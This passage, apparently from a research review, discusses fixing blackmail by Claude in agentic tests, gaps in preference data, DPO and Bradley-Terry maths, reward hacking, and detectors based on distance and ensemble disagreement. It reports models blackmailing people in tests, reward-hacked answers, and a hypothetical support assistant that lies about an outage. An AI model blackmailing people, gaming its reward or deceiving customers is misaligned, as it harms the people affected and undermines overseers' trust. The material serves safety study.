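They then generated new answers to the same kind of dilemma, using instructions that encouraged the model to discuss its ethical reasons, and removed those instructions before training. The old and new answers both showed the right action, but only the new ones consistently explained why it was right. Training on the new answers cut the rate to about 3%, and nearly tripling the amount of data cut it to about 1%.

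The most efficient dataset contained no tool use. In it, a person asks for advice about their own ethical dilemma, such as whether to get around a rule to reach a reasonable goal, and Claude answers carefully. With 3 million tokens (word fragments) of these conversations, the model did as well on the tests as with about 85 million tokens of the closely matched dilemmas, and it did better on a broader assessment of misbehaviour. A coverage check that ranked the datasets by their resemblance to the tests would have put this one last.

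The quality of the advice made a large difference. In the final step of preparing the data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should think and behave. Without that step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%, even though the data covered the same situations.

Two other additions worked without resembling the tests closely:

- **Documents and stories:** Training on texts about the constitution, together with fiction about well-behaved AI, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% in a separate experiment. The stories were not about blackmail.
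- **Unused tools:** The researchers added descriptions of tools to ordinary chat tasks and made the background instructions more varied. The model never needed the tools, yet its behaviour in the tests improved faster during training, by a small but significant amount.

The second result gives some direct support to the explanation that the blackmail came from a lack of tool-use examples in training, although the researchers changed the instructions at the same time. The advice data count against a simple version of this explanation, because training on them fixed the behaviour without adding tool-use examples. A successful fix doesn't show what caused the problem, so the lack of tool-use examples may have been only one of several causes.

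Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas that closely copied the tests, and the model's blackmail rate fell almost to zero. In situations far from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had not trained on such dilemmas. After this training, a good score on the blackmail test was weak evidence of how Sonnet 4.5 would behave elsewhere.

In July 2026, Anthropic described further harmful behaviour by leading models acting as agents, although there had been substantial progress on the original blackmail tests. Its researchers found this behaviour by imagining situations in which an agent could do harm, simulating them and watching what the models did.

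## Preference datasets: comparisons that were never made

A list of training prompts can show that a language or a tool is missing. Preference data can also lack particular answers, which a list of prompts would not reveal. Suppose a customer asks an internet provider's support assistant whether last night's outage is over, and it isn't. Labellers compare an honest answer with a vague one and choose the honest one. If they never see the false answer "yes, it's over", the data include the question but no judgement of that answer.

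What training does with the false answer then depends on how the method turns comparisons into scores.

### From comparisons to scores

Most reward models rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparisons. It assumes that each answer y to a prompt x has a score r(x, y), and that the chance of a labeller preferring y to another answer y′ depends only on the difference between their scores:

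P(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A difference of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a difference of 2 gives it an 88% chance. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimizing the average of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). Adding 10 to the score of every answer to a prompt would leave this loss unchanged. The data only provide information about how answers score relative to the ones labellers compared them with.

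DPO uses the same formula but takes the scores from the language model itself. If π(y) is the probability that the model gives to an answer during training, and π_ref(y) is the probability under the reference model it started from, the loss for one comparison is:

−log σ(β log[π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)] − β log[π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected)])

An answer's score is therefore β times the logarithm of the factor by which its probability has changed. The constant β determines how much probabilities must change to express a given preference.

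### An answer that the loss ignores

Let A be the honest answer about the outage, B the vague one and C the false one. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10, and the data say only that A beats B. Here are two models that DPO could produce:

| Model | A (honest) | B (vague) | C (false) | A relative to reference | B relative to reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 1 | 1 |
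| Mostly honest | 0.675 | 0.225 | 0.10 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Mostly false | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.067 | 0.022 |

In both trained models, the ratio for A is three times the ratio for B. With β at 1, the difference in scores is log 3, the predicted chance that A beats B is 75%, and the loss is 0.29. One model tells customers the truth about two thirds of the time and the other lies 96% of the time, yet both have the same DPO loss, which does not include C.

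The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far each model has moved from the reference, does distinguish the two. It is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the trained model's answers, and it is 0.12 for the mostly honest model and 2.05 for the mostly false one.

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, worked out what preference data must include to rule out such failures. Their global coverage condition limits the ratio of any answer's probability under any model that training might produce to its probability in the data. They assume that the answers in the data come from the reference model. If the reference model gives every possible answer a probability of at least 0.10, the limit is 10. When the condition holds, the gap between DPO and the best possible model is at most proportional to this limit times the square root of DPO's average squared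 error in the scores.

They prove that DPO has no guarantee when this condition fails. Suppose the reference model gives A and B a probability of 0.5 each and never gives C, and the ideal trained model would give A, B and C probabilities of 0.75, 0.25 and 0. DPO learns scores for A and B that are only slightly too low, so their probabilities come out 2% short, at 0.735 and 0.245. The remaining 0.02 goes to C. Because the reference model never gives C, the KL divergence from it is infinite, and so is the penalty in the objective that DPO was meant to optimize.

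A real language model gives every text some probability, so the penalty would be finite. But many texts have a tiny probability, which makes the limit in the guarantee extremely large. The theorem shows how DPO can go wrong but doesn't estimate how often it does.

Online methods, in which a reward model scores the language model's new answers, need less data coverage than offline methods because they maximize the average score minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model. If the reward model's scores stay between −R and R, the trained model's divergence cannot exceed 2R/β, so the data only have to cover models within that distance of the reference.

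In the outage example, suppose scores run from −1 to 1 and β is 1. Even if the reward model gave C the top score and both other answers the bottom one, C's probability would rise only to 45%. With a weaker penalty, at β = 0.1, it would rise above 99%. The penalty limits the harm from a missing comparison only if it is strong enough, and it does not supply the missing judgement. Song and colleagues also note that the coverage needed within the permitted distance can itself be very large.

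One experiment tested the idea by adding a KL penalty, measured on the model's own new answers, to DPO. On a summarization task, this cut a small model's divergence from 44.9 to 27.1 and raised its win rate, as judged by GPT-4, from 42.2% to 46.4%. The win rate of a model twice the size rose from 44.4% to 50.5%. The experiment measured ordinary summaries, so the results support using the penalty but don't show what happens to answers missing from the data.

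### How a model fills the gap

The outage example treats A, B and C as unrelated, but a language model uses the same parameters for all of them, so training on two answers also changes the probability of the third. Song and colleagues illustrate this with three answers described by two shared features, where the middle answer is a blend of the other two. Suppose the answers are evasive, partly frank and fully frank, each with a starting probability of one third, and the only comparison in the data prefers partly frank to evasive. Training increases the weight on frankness, and by the time the partly frank answer is three times as probable as the evasive one, the three probabilities are 0.08, 0.23 and 0.69. Both answers in the data have become less probable, while the fully frank answer, which is the best of the three and which no labeller saw, has become more probable.

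The same process can favour a bad answer. If the preferred answers in the data were also warmer in tone, the model might shift towards warmth, and a warm lie about the outage could gain the most. As in CoinRun, the outcome depends on which feature the model learns, and comparisons in which frankness and warmth always go together cannot determine that.

Another remedy is to collect new comparisons during training. Once a model starts to give answer C, C appears among the next answers to be labelled, and labellers can reject it. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) analyses this version of DPO and finds that coverage can improve with every round. To cut the error to a tenth, DPO on a fixed dataset needs about a hundred times as many comparisons, whereas the repeated version, under the paper's assumptions, needs only a fixed number of extra rounds.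 *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) keeps the dataset fixed and aims for a method that needs the dataset to cover only the best model's answers well.

### Margin and connectivity

Coverage conditions refer to every model that training might produce, and nobody can list all those models for a real dataset. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proposes two quantities that a developer could come closer to calculating.

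The margin of a pair is the difference between the two answers' true scores. A reward model ranks the pair correctly as long as its error in estimating the margin is smaller than the margin, so a larger margin allows a larger error.

Connectivity describes how well the training comparisons pin down the scores that will matter in use. Take two scoring rules, f and g, that the reward model could have learned. Connectivity is the lowest value, over all such pairs of rules, of this ratio:

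(average over training pairs of [(f(y) − f(y′)) − (g(y) − g(y′))]²) / (variance of f(y) − g(y) over the answers met in use)

The numerator measures how much the two rules disagree about the training comparisons, and the denominator measures how much they disagree about answers in deployment. A value near 0 means that two rules can agree on almost all the training data and still rank new answers differently.

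For the outage question, suppose all three answers are equally common in use and the reward model can give each one any score. If labellers only compare A with B, connectivity is 0, because C's score could be anything. If half the comparisons are between A and B and half are between B and C, connectivity is 1.5, because A and C are linked through B. If all three pairs are equally common, connectivity is 3. The comparisons must link all the answers, but they need not include every pair.

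In simulations with 16 items, accuracy was consistently poor when connectivity was low. Raising connectivity improved accuracy only when the margins were already large enough.

Pukdee and colleagues then tried both measures on real preference data. They took 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets and trained a simple reward model on each, using embeddings from an unchanged Llama model with 8 billion parameters. HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF emphasize safety, SHP uses votes on Reddit answers, and UltraFeedback covers general instructions. They tested all four reward models on the same UltraFeedback test set, with labels from a stronger reward model.

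| Training data | Margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.30 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.85 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.14 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 8.96 | 82.2% |

HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF had fair margins but low connectivity to the test data, and they did worse than SHP, which had the smallest margins and the highest connectivity. UltraFeedback did best, with large margins and moderate connectivity. Pukdee and colleagues conclude that a reward model needs both margin and connectivity.

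Four datasets are too few to establish much. Ranking them by connectivity gives a rank correlation with accuracy of 0.6, and a random ordering would do at least that well about one time in five. UltraFeedback was also tested on its own kind of data, which leaves three cases of transfer. Among those three, SHP had both the highest connectivity and the highest accuracy, but PKU-SafeRLHF had about a quarter of the connectivity of HH-RLHF and was no less accurate. With two measures and four results, one can explain almost any ordering after seeing it.

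Someone would have made the same guess about SHP knowing only that two of the datasets were about safety and the test was not. The experiment did not include that baseline. Still, connectivity has a practical advantage over most of the signals discussed so far, because a developer can calculate it from the training pairs and a sample of answers from the intended use, before anyone has labelled a failure. The margin is harder to use because it depends on the true scores that the reward model is supposed to learn.

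### From one preference dataset to another

Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran a larger set of transfer tests in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*. They trained reward models on each of three helpfulness datasets and three harmlessness datasets, then tested each model on all three datasets in its category. The table shows the accuracy on the helpfulness datasets of 8-billion-parameter Llama reward models trained on the original labels.

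| Trained on | Tested on HelpSteer3 | Tested on Anthropic Helpful | Tested on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 79.3% | 61.0% | 73.5% |
| Anthropic Helpful | 67.8% | 72.6% | 71.5% |
| UltraFeedback | 71.3% | 64.7% | 77.3% |

Guessing would score 50%. Of the three models, the one trained on HelpSteer3 scored highest on HelpSteer3 and lowest on Anthropic Helpful, where it was nearly 12 points behind the model trained on that dataset. Across both categories and two model families, reward models scored an average of 5.2 points lower on a dataset they weren't trained on than models that were trained on it.

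The main experiments tested whether a large reward model can outperform the small "teacher" model that labels its training data. This matters because people may eventually have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. Gains over the teacher on the training dataset poorly predicted gains on other datasets. A Llama model trained on labels for Anthropic's harmlessness data was 3.1 points more accurate than its teacher on new examples from that dataset and 2.0 points more accurate on PKU-SafeRLHF, but no more accurate on RAIL. A Qwen model trained on UltraFeedback did 0.4 points worse than its teacher on that dataset but 3.6 points better on HelpSteer3.

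Le and colleagues reduced the problem by penalizing a reward model when its internal representations moved far from those it had before training. This cut the extra losses on unfamiliar data caused by the small teacher's labels from 1.15 points to 0.23, but it could not remove the 5.2 points that remained even with the original labels.

Missing comparisons are only one possible cause of those losses. A typical HelpSteer3 prompt is more than three times as long as one from Anthropic Helpful, and its preferred answers are about seven times as long. The labellers also differ, with people grading the answers in HelpSteer3 and GPT-4 grading those in UltraFeedback. If two sets of labellers judge by different standards, a reward model that learned one set's preferences perfectly will still be marked wrong where the other set disagrees, and broader coverage won't fix that. Because these differences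 occurred together, Le and colleagues could not say how much each contributed.

Other recent tests show the same pattern. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) trained reward models on three preference datasets and found that, on each dataset, the model trained on it usually did best. Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, tested 24 reward models on prompts written so that each of several candidate answers would be right for someone. The best model chose correctly 49.27% of the time. Zhou and Li argue that earlier tests missed this weakness because their designers assumed everyone wants the same thing.

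### When one score averages many people

Even a dataset that compares every pair of answers can hide what a small group wants. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a chatbot that helps American students apply to college. Most of its users come from wealthier families and prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. Training on their feedback teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less. This saves most users a little reading but may leave poorer students unaware of how they could pay for college.

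Suppose 80 of 100 students lose 1 point when an answer mentions the grant and the other 20 gain 20 points. Students gain an average of 3.2 points from the mention, but the answer that includes it wins only 20% of comparisons, so a Bradley-Terry reward model will score that answer below the one that leaves it out. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that such a model ranks answers by Borda count, the average share of comparisons an answer wins against the others. They also proved that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data, because a comparison records which answer someone preferred but not how much it mattered to them.

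Their remedy, distributional preference learning, gives each answer a range of scores. In one version, the reward model predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each answer. With Φ as the cumulative normal distribution, the predicted chance that answer a beats answer b is:

Φ((μ_a − μ_b)/√(σ_a² + σ_b²))

Answers that some people love and others hate should get a large σ. To summarize a dataset, the method divides the variance of the means by the sum of that variance and the average σ². The result, r², is 1 if the answers account for all the variation in scores, and it falls as unrecorded factors, such as who the labeller was, account for more of it.

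Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on HH-RLHF, where some labellers chose the more helpful answer and others the more harmless one. r² was 0.89 on the helpful part alone and 0.77 on the harmless part, but fell to 0.53 on the two combined, even though the training data didn't show which instruction each labeller had followed. They also used another version of the method to score answers by the low end of their predicted range, which penalizes divisive answers. On prompts designed to trick chatbots, this scored the harmful answer above the safe one 13.4% of the time, compared with 25.1% for an ordinary reward model.

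This experiment mixed two large groups with opposed instructions, and such a mixture is much easier to detect than a small group of people with unusual needs. A developer who had only the combined data would also have nothing to compare the r² of 0.53 with, and so would not know whether it was low.

The method was much weaker on ordinary disagreements between labellers. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets in which several people had judged each pair of answers. Labellers disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other. The researchers tested whether reward models could be used to identify the pairs that had strongly divided labellers. Bradley-Terry models did slightly worse than chance, with AUROCs between 0.44 and 0.49. The mean-and-deviation method as originally proposed reached 0.55 and 0.57, and improved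 versions reached 0.58 to 0.65.

A disagreement also doesn't necessarily reveal a neglected group. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that the most common cause was response length, which contributed to 38% of disagreements in one dataset and 44% in the other. Whether to refuse a request or comply with it contributed to about 5%. A developer who searched the support data for divisive answers might mostly find disagreements about length.

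### When a group's small share did predict errors

Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *PAFO*, measured the effect on minorities directly by comparing how often reward models predicted the choices of users with common preferences and users with uncommon ones. They used two benchmarks with known groups of users, Personal-LLM and DSP.

| Reward model | Personal-LLM, minority | Personal-LLM, majority | DSP, minority | DSP, majority |
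|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bradley-Terry | 56.7% | 87.9% | 31.5% | 78.8% |
| Extra weight on minority data | 73.3% | 90.1% | 72.7% | 76.4% |
| PAFO | 75.0% | 91.1% | 74.5% | 78.7% |

On DSP, the ordinary model predicted the minority's preferences much less accurately than random guessing would. It had learned the majority's taste and applied it to people who wanted the opposite. The averages imply that minorities supplied only about 15% of the test comparisons, so overall accuracy was still 71.7%, which largely hid the problem.

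Giving the reward model information about each user did not reliably help. Of three existing methods for doing so, two scored 31% and 34% for the DSP minority, and the third scored 70%. The PAFO method trains a specialist reward model for each group, then trains a single model to reproduce the specialists' judgements. It requires group labels during training but not afterward.

Group size did predict failure on Personal-LLM, where accuracy rose strongly with the share of users who had similar preferences. This link is clearer than the one between a language's share of web text and refusal rates, probably because the groups in these benchmarks are defined by their preferences. Portuguese-speaking customers who want the same honest answers as everyone else would lose little if a model followed the majority's preferences. To be poorly served, a group has to be small and also disagree with the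 majority, so size alone isn't enough to identify the groups at risk.

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) proposes training several reward models at once when nobody has recorded which groups the labellers belong to. If 30% of labellers prefer one answer, about 30% of the reward models should score it higher. This preserves the minority's view without identifying anyone, but it requires several people to label the same pairs.

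### Answers that no labeller was offered

All these methods assume that someone had the chance to choose the answer they wanted. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption by surveying 15,000 people in five countries. Participants saw everyday chatbot prompts with several answers, including a pair written to express opposite values. The contrasts were secular versus traditional values and self-expression versus survival, meaning economic and physical security. People's choices varied widely within every country. The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 language models. Nearly all the models' English answers leaned towards secular and self-expressive values, and they matched only 41% of people's preferences.

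Preference datasets usually get their candidate answers from such models. When the researchers sampled four answers to each prompt in the usual way, only 15% of the sets included an answer expressing traditional values, and 30% included one expressing survival values. In the remaining sets, labellers with those values could not choose an answer that expressed them.

To test whether this matters for training, they took the prompts from PRISM, a preference dataset with an unusually diverse group of labellers, and created versions that differed only in the candidate answers. The same GPT-4o judge labelled every version according to a chosen value. One version used PRISM's own answers, which came from 21 models. In another, a single model wrote four answers at once when told to "Generate four responses that represent diverse values." The researchers fine-tuned models on each version and measured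 how often the judge rated their answers as expressing the chosen value better than the original model's answers did.

The fine-tuned models won close to half the time with PRISM's own answers, so training had achieved almost nothing. They won roughly 70% to 90% of the time with the deliberately varied answers. The exact rates are uncertain because the same judge provided both the labels and the scores, and it was right on only 78% to 86% of hand-labelled pairs. But its errors applied to both versions, and only the candidate answers had changed. This is the most direct evidence that missing comparisons cause training to fail, since the other studies compared datasets that differed in many ways.

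Varied answers also made it easier to teach secular and self-expressive values, which were already common. If all four answers to a prompt are secular, a labeller who prefers secular answers cannot show it and will choose based on length or tone instead. The support data could have the same problem with honesty. If every candidate answer about the outage is honest, the assistant can't learn from the labels to prefer honest answers, and nothing in the dataset will look unusual.

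A developer can check for this before paying for any labels by counting the prompts whose candidate answers differ on a given value. Someone still has to choose the values. Zhang, Milli and colleagues took theirs from decades of international surveys, but no such survey covers the ways a support assistant might mislead a customer.

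## Reward models: does distance from the training data mark errors?

A reward model must score answers that no labeller compared, because training keeps changing what the language model writes. It will score some of these answers higher than people would, and training then makes them more common, which researchers call reward hacking. If labellers at the internet provider usually preferred longer and more apologetic replies, the support assistant might learn to write long apologies that don't say whether the outage is over.

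Ordinary testing reveals little about such errors. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed, then fine-tuned each five times on the same preference data. On two tasks, post summarization and helpful dialogue, the 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons, with a standard deviation of at most 0.8 percentage points. But when two models from different pretraining runs were each used to pick the best of 16 new answers, their choices differed more than half the time.

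If hacked answers are unlike the reward model's training data, a developer could catch them by measuring their distance from that data, without anyone having to judge each answer.

### A distance that allows for normal variation

Plain distance is a poor guide to what is unusual because it weights every direction equally. Suppose a representation describes each support answer by two numbers, its length and its relevance to the question. Ordinary answers vary a lot in length (a variance of 1) and hardly at all in relevance (a variance of 0.01). An answer one unit longer than average and an answer one unit less relevant than average are both at a plain distance of 1, even though the first is unremarkable and the second is very strange.

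Mahalanobis distance measures each step against the usual spread in that direction:

D(s) = √((s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ))

Here s is the answer's representation, μ is the average of a set of reference answers, and Σ is their covariance matrix, which describes how much each number in the representation varies and how the numbers vary together. The long answer is now at a distance of √(1²/1) = 1 and the irrelevant one at a distance of √(1²/0.01) = 10.

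### Hacked answers as outliers in InfoRM

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, apply this distance inside a reward model called InfoRM. It compresses each answer into 128 or 256 numbers and calculates the score from those numbers alone. The compression is deliberately noisy. For each number, the model outputs a mean m and a standard deviation v, then passes on a random draw from that range. Training combines the usual Bradley-Terry loss with a penalty on each number for departing from a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1:

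½(m² + v² − 1 − log v²)

A number with exactly that mean and standard deviation for every answer incurs no penalty, but it carries no information. One with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.1 is precise and incurs a penalty of 3.8. Miao and colleagues recommend multiplying the penalty by 0.1, which reduces it to 0.38. For comparison, guessing at random between two answers gives a loss of 0.69. The reward model therefore lowers its total loss by keeping details that help it predict labellers' choices and blurring the rest.

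The compression seems to help the reward model generalize. InfoRM beat an ordinary reward model by an average of 2 points on four tests unlike its training data, while the average difference on familiar data was only 0.3 points.

Miao and colleagues trained InfoRM on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, then used it to examine answers from four language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2.5), before and after reinforcement learning. GPT-4 marked an answer given after reinforcement learning as hacked if it was very repetitive, too cautious to answer a harmless question, or far off topic. For all four models and on all 15 datasets, the hacked answers were much farther from the model's earlier answers than the other later answers were.

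Whether outliers marked reward hacking depended on both the representation and the distance measure. In a test with Llama 2, neither plain distance nor cosine distance, which compares only directions, clearly separated the hacked answers. In an ordinary reward model's representation, outliers did not reliably correspond to hacking.

To turn the distance into a detector, Miao and colleagues assume that the earlier answers follow a multivariate normal distribution. The squared distances of ordinary answers then follow a chi-squared distribution, and the detector flags any new answer at a distance that fewer than 1% of ordinary answers would reach. With 128 numbers, the cut-off is a distance of about 13, while a typical ordinary answer lies at about 11. The share of flagged answers, which Miao and colleagues call MOP, was low early in reinforcement learning and rose sharply later in runs that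 used an ordinary reward model. Using MOP to stop such a run early produced answers that GPT-4 rated better than those from letting it finish or adding a KL penalty.

They also tried subtracting a multiple of the distance from the reward during training. GPT-4 compared the resulting Llama 2 model with one trained on InfoRM without this penalty. On prompts about harmful requests, it preferred the model trained with the penalty in 39% of comparisons and the other model in 16%. On helpfulness prompts, where InfoRM alone had already removed the visible hacking, the figures were 28% and 24%.

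So the distance was useful in training, but it is less clear how well it identifies individual errors. MOP counts outliers whether or not they are hacked, and the evidence on single answers is in plots, not counts of hits and false alarms. GPT-4's three criteria also describe answers that look odd. A short, fluent message saying the outage is over would pass all three even if false, so the labels could not test whether distance reveals that kind of error.

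InfoRM also does not measure distance from the reward model's training data, because its reference answers come from the language model before reinforcement learning. A theoretical argument in the paper assumes that the preference data contain answers of the same kind, but at least some of the answers in Anthropic's data came from a much larger model. An answer could therefore be normal for the language model and still be unlike any that labellers compared.

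### What disagreement between reward models measures

Another way to look for unreliable scores is to train several reward models, called an ensemble, and see where they disagree. Their scores for an answer should differ more when the preference data don't determine how good it is.

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, tested whether disagreement among reward models tracks their errors on comparisons of summaries. They took the labels from another model's predictions, so they knew the correct probability for every pair. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.36 at best. In a separate test on human labels, selecting pairs by disagreement worked no better than selecting them at random. Gleave and Irving suspect that the reward models were too alike because they all started from the same language model.

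Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles worked better when their members came from different pretraining runs, but the members still shared some mistakes. In one example, every reward model in an ensemble gave a high score to a long-winded reply that did not answer the question.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain mathematically why disagreement misses such cases. Suppose each of J reward models makes an error with two independent parts, one that all the models share (with variance C) and one of its own (with variance U). The error of their average score has variance C + U/J. The expected disagreement, measured as the variance among the scores, is U(J − 1)/J, which does not depend on C at all. Here are two ensembles of five:

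| Ensemble | C | U | Expected disagreement | Error variance of the average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly shared mistakes | 1 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 1.02 |
| Only separate mistakes | 0 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

The ensemble with shared mistakes disagrees a tenth as much, yet its average score is far less accurate.

Afrin and Shihab also prove that the scores alone cannot reveal a shared error. If all five reward models give the false answer about the outage a score of 2, its true value may be 2, or it may be −1 with every model overrating it by 3. To find out, someone has to check the scores against an outside judgement. According to *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026), a language model trained against an ensemble whose members share a bias converges on whatever their biased average favours.

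An ensemble's uncertainty may also fail to rise on unfamiliar topics. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) compared a five-member ensemble with PURM, a single reward model that gives each answer a mean and a standard deviation, as distributional preference learning does. PURM treats an answer as uncertain if its range of scores overlaps heavily with those of other answers. PURM's uncertainty was higher for mathematics, law, Chinese and Japanese than for ordinary chat, while the ensemble's was about the same for all of them.

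### Closer answers and more disagreement

In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) found more disagreement on answers closer to the training data, the reverse of what we would expect if distance from the data caused disagreement. They trained three versions of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with DPO, each with a different β. A higher β is meant to hold a model closer to its starting point. They then trained each version further on school mathematics problems, using the average score of three small reward models as the reward.

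The distance in the table is the cosine distance between a version's answers and the centre of the reward models' training data, measured before the second stage. Hacking damage is the total amount by which the reward exceeded true accuracy over that stage, with both expressed relative to their starting values.

| β | Distance from training data | Disagreement | Hacking damage |
|---|---|---|---|
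| 0.310 | 0.175 | 1.80 | 31.1 |
| 1.000 | In between | 2.03 | 43.0 |
| 2.379 | 0.163 | 2.09 | 145.8 |

The rank correlations with β are perfect (1 for disagreement and damage, −1 for distance), but each rests on only three settings. Three values can be ordered in six ways, so a perfect correlation in a given direction arises by chance one time in six, and in either direction one time in three. Three points therefore cannot support the p < 0.05 that the paper reports for the link between β and damage. The three correlations also aren't independent evidence, because they all describe the same three models.

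In this experiment, the model whose answers lay closest to the training data produced the most disagreement. If repeated runs gave the same order, that would refute the idea that closeness guarantees agreement, but it would not show that closeness usually increases disagreement or causes hacking. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that they would need more settings, models and tasks to generalize.

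The paper's introduction and conclusion describe the high-β answers as outside the reward models' training distribution, but its measurements put them closer to it. The gap between reward and accuracy was negative for most of training and reached −3 million for the lowest β. The damage figures count only the periods when the gap was positive, so they may reveal little about the runs as a whole.

Sahoo and colleagues used cosine distance in an ordinary reward model. Miao and colleagues had found both cosine distance and the representations of ordinary reward models unreliable for detecting hacking, so the two results don't contradict each other.

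### Unfamiliar answers and wrong answers

A more general objection to every method of this kind is that an answer's familiarity doesn't determine whether it is correct. An honest reply in Portuguese may lie far from mostly English training data, while a false reply such as "Yes, the outage is over" may be one of the most common sentences in that data.

Many detectors measure unfamiliarity poorly. An obvious approach is to train a model to estimate how probable each input is and flag the improbable ones. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained such a model on the animals and vehicles of CIFAR-10. It assigned higher probability to pictures of house numbers than to new CIFAR-10 photographs (2.389 against 3.464 bits per dimension, where lower means more probable). A model trained on pictures of clothing likewise assigned higher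 probability to handwritten digits than to new pictures of clothing (1.833 against 2.958). The effect also appeared in two other types of model. For the type they analysed, Nalisnick and colleagues trace it partly to how much the pixels vary in each collection.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) make a similar case against detectors that rely on a classifier in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. They trained a classifier to distinguish airplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy, then showed it dogs. Its training had not required it to distinguish dogs from cats, so its representations of the two overlapped almost entirely. Mahalanobis distance identified the dogs as unfamiliar with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance.

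A classifier's uncertainty has a different weakness, because it concerns which of the known labels is right. It can therefore be high for a familiar picture of two objects and low for a strange picture that fits one label well. More training data can make the problem worse. Li and colleagues measured uncertainty about a classifier's parameters, the kind that ensembles are meant to approximate. As the familiar data grew, this uncertainty shrank and became less useful for spotting unfamiliar pictures.

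They found the same weakness in text, with a model trained on MultiNLI. A cut-off on the model's uncertainty scores that accepted 95% of familiar examples also accepted more than 95% of examples from SNLI. But SNLI uses the same task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, so the model may have answered many of its examples correctly, and someone looking for errors would not want those flagged.

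PURM's accuracy also suggests that topic is a poor guide to error. On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, it chose the better answer 96% of the time in both ordinary chat and reasoning, but only 50% of the time, no better than guessing, in the harder chat section. Its confidence can also be misleading. When Sun and colleagues reversed a growing share of the training labels, PURM's uncertainty rose until half were reversed, then fell as the model became more confident in the wrong preferences.

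### What a trained representation keeps

InfoRM suggests a reply to this objection. A general embedding reflects all the ways answers can differ, including many that people do not care about. A representation trained to predict preferences should keep mainly the differences people care about, so its outliers are more likely to be answers people would dislike. This would explain why outliers indicated reward hacking in InfoRM but did not do so reliably in an ordinary reward model.

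However, the classifier that confused dogs with cats also had a representation trained for its task. It lacked the features that identify dogs because no training label depended on them. Compression could make such omissions more likely. If labellers never saw the false answer about the outage, and truthfulness never decided their other choices, InfoRM's penalty favours a representation that retains less information about truthfulness. The false answer would then be close to ordinary answers in that representation. The same gap in the training data that makes the score wrong could therefore also prevent the detector from flagging the error.

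Distance also doesn't measure whether an answer is better or worse. An exceptionally clear and helpful answer could be as far from the language model's earlier answers as one that exploits the reward model's errors, so a penalty on distance would discourage both.

All these methods score new answers, not training examples. InfoRM's detector needs answers written during reinforcement learning, so it can help a developer decide when to stop a run but can't use the preference data to predict how the run will go. A developer could compute the same distances for the answers in the preference data, but none of these studies tested whether outliers among those answers predict later reward hacking.

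## The Dolci preference data: predicting what training will change

Ideally, a developer could read the preference data before training and learn which habits the data will strengthen. Ai2 (2026), the research institute behind the Olmo models, points out that preference training that improves a model overall might still weaken a safeguard in a particular context.

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, tried to predict such side effects from Dolci, a set of about 260,000 preference pairs that Ai2 built for Olmo 3. They measured which characteristics distinguished the preferred answers from the rejected ones, rather than searching for outliers, and predicted that DPO would shift a model's answers in the same direction.

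Dolci is a good test because many of its preference labels depend only on which model wrote each response. According to *Olmo 3*, the labels in those pairs favour Qwen3 32B over the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B, so training on them can reinforce any habit that is more common in the larger model.

### Reading features from a model's activity

As a language model processes text, it represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations. A single number in the list seldom has a clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that rewrites the list as a longer one in which most entries are zero. *The Anatomy of Alignment* (2025) gives the formula for the rewriting step:

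f = ReLU(Wx + b)

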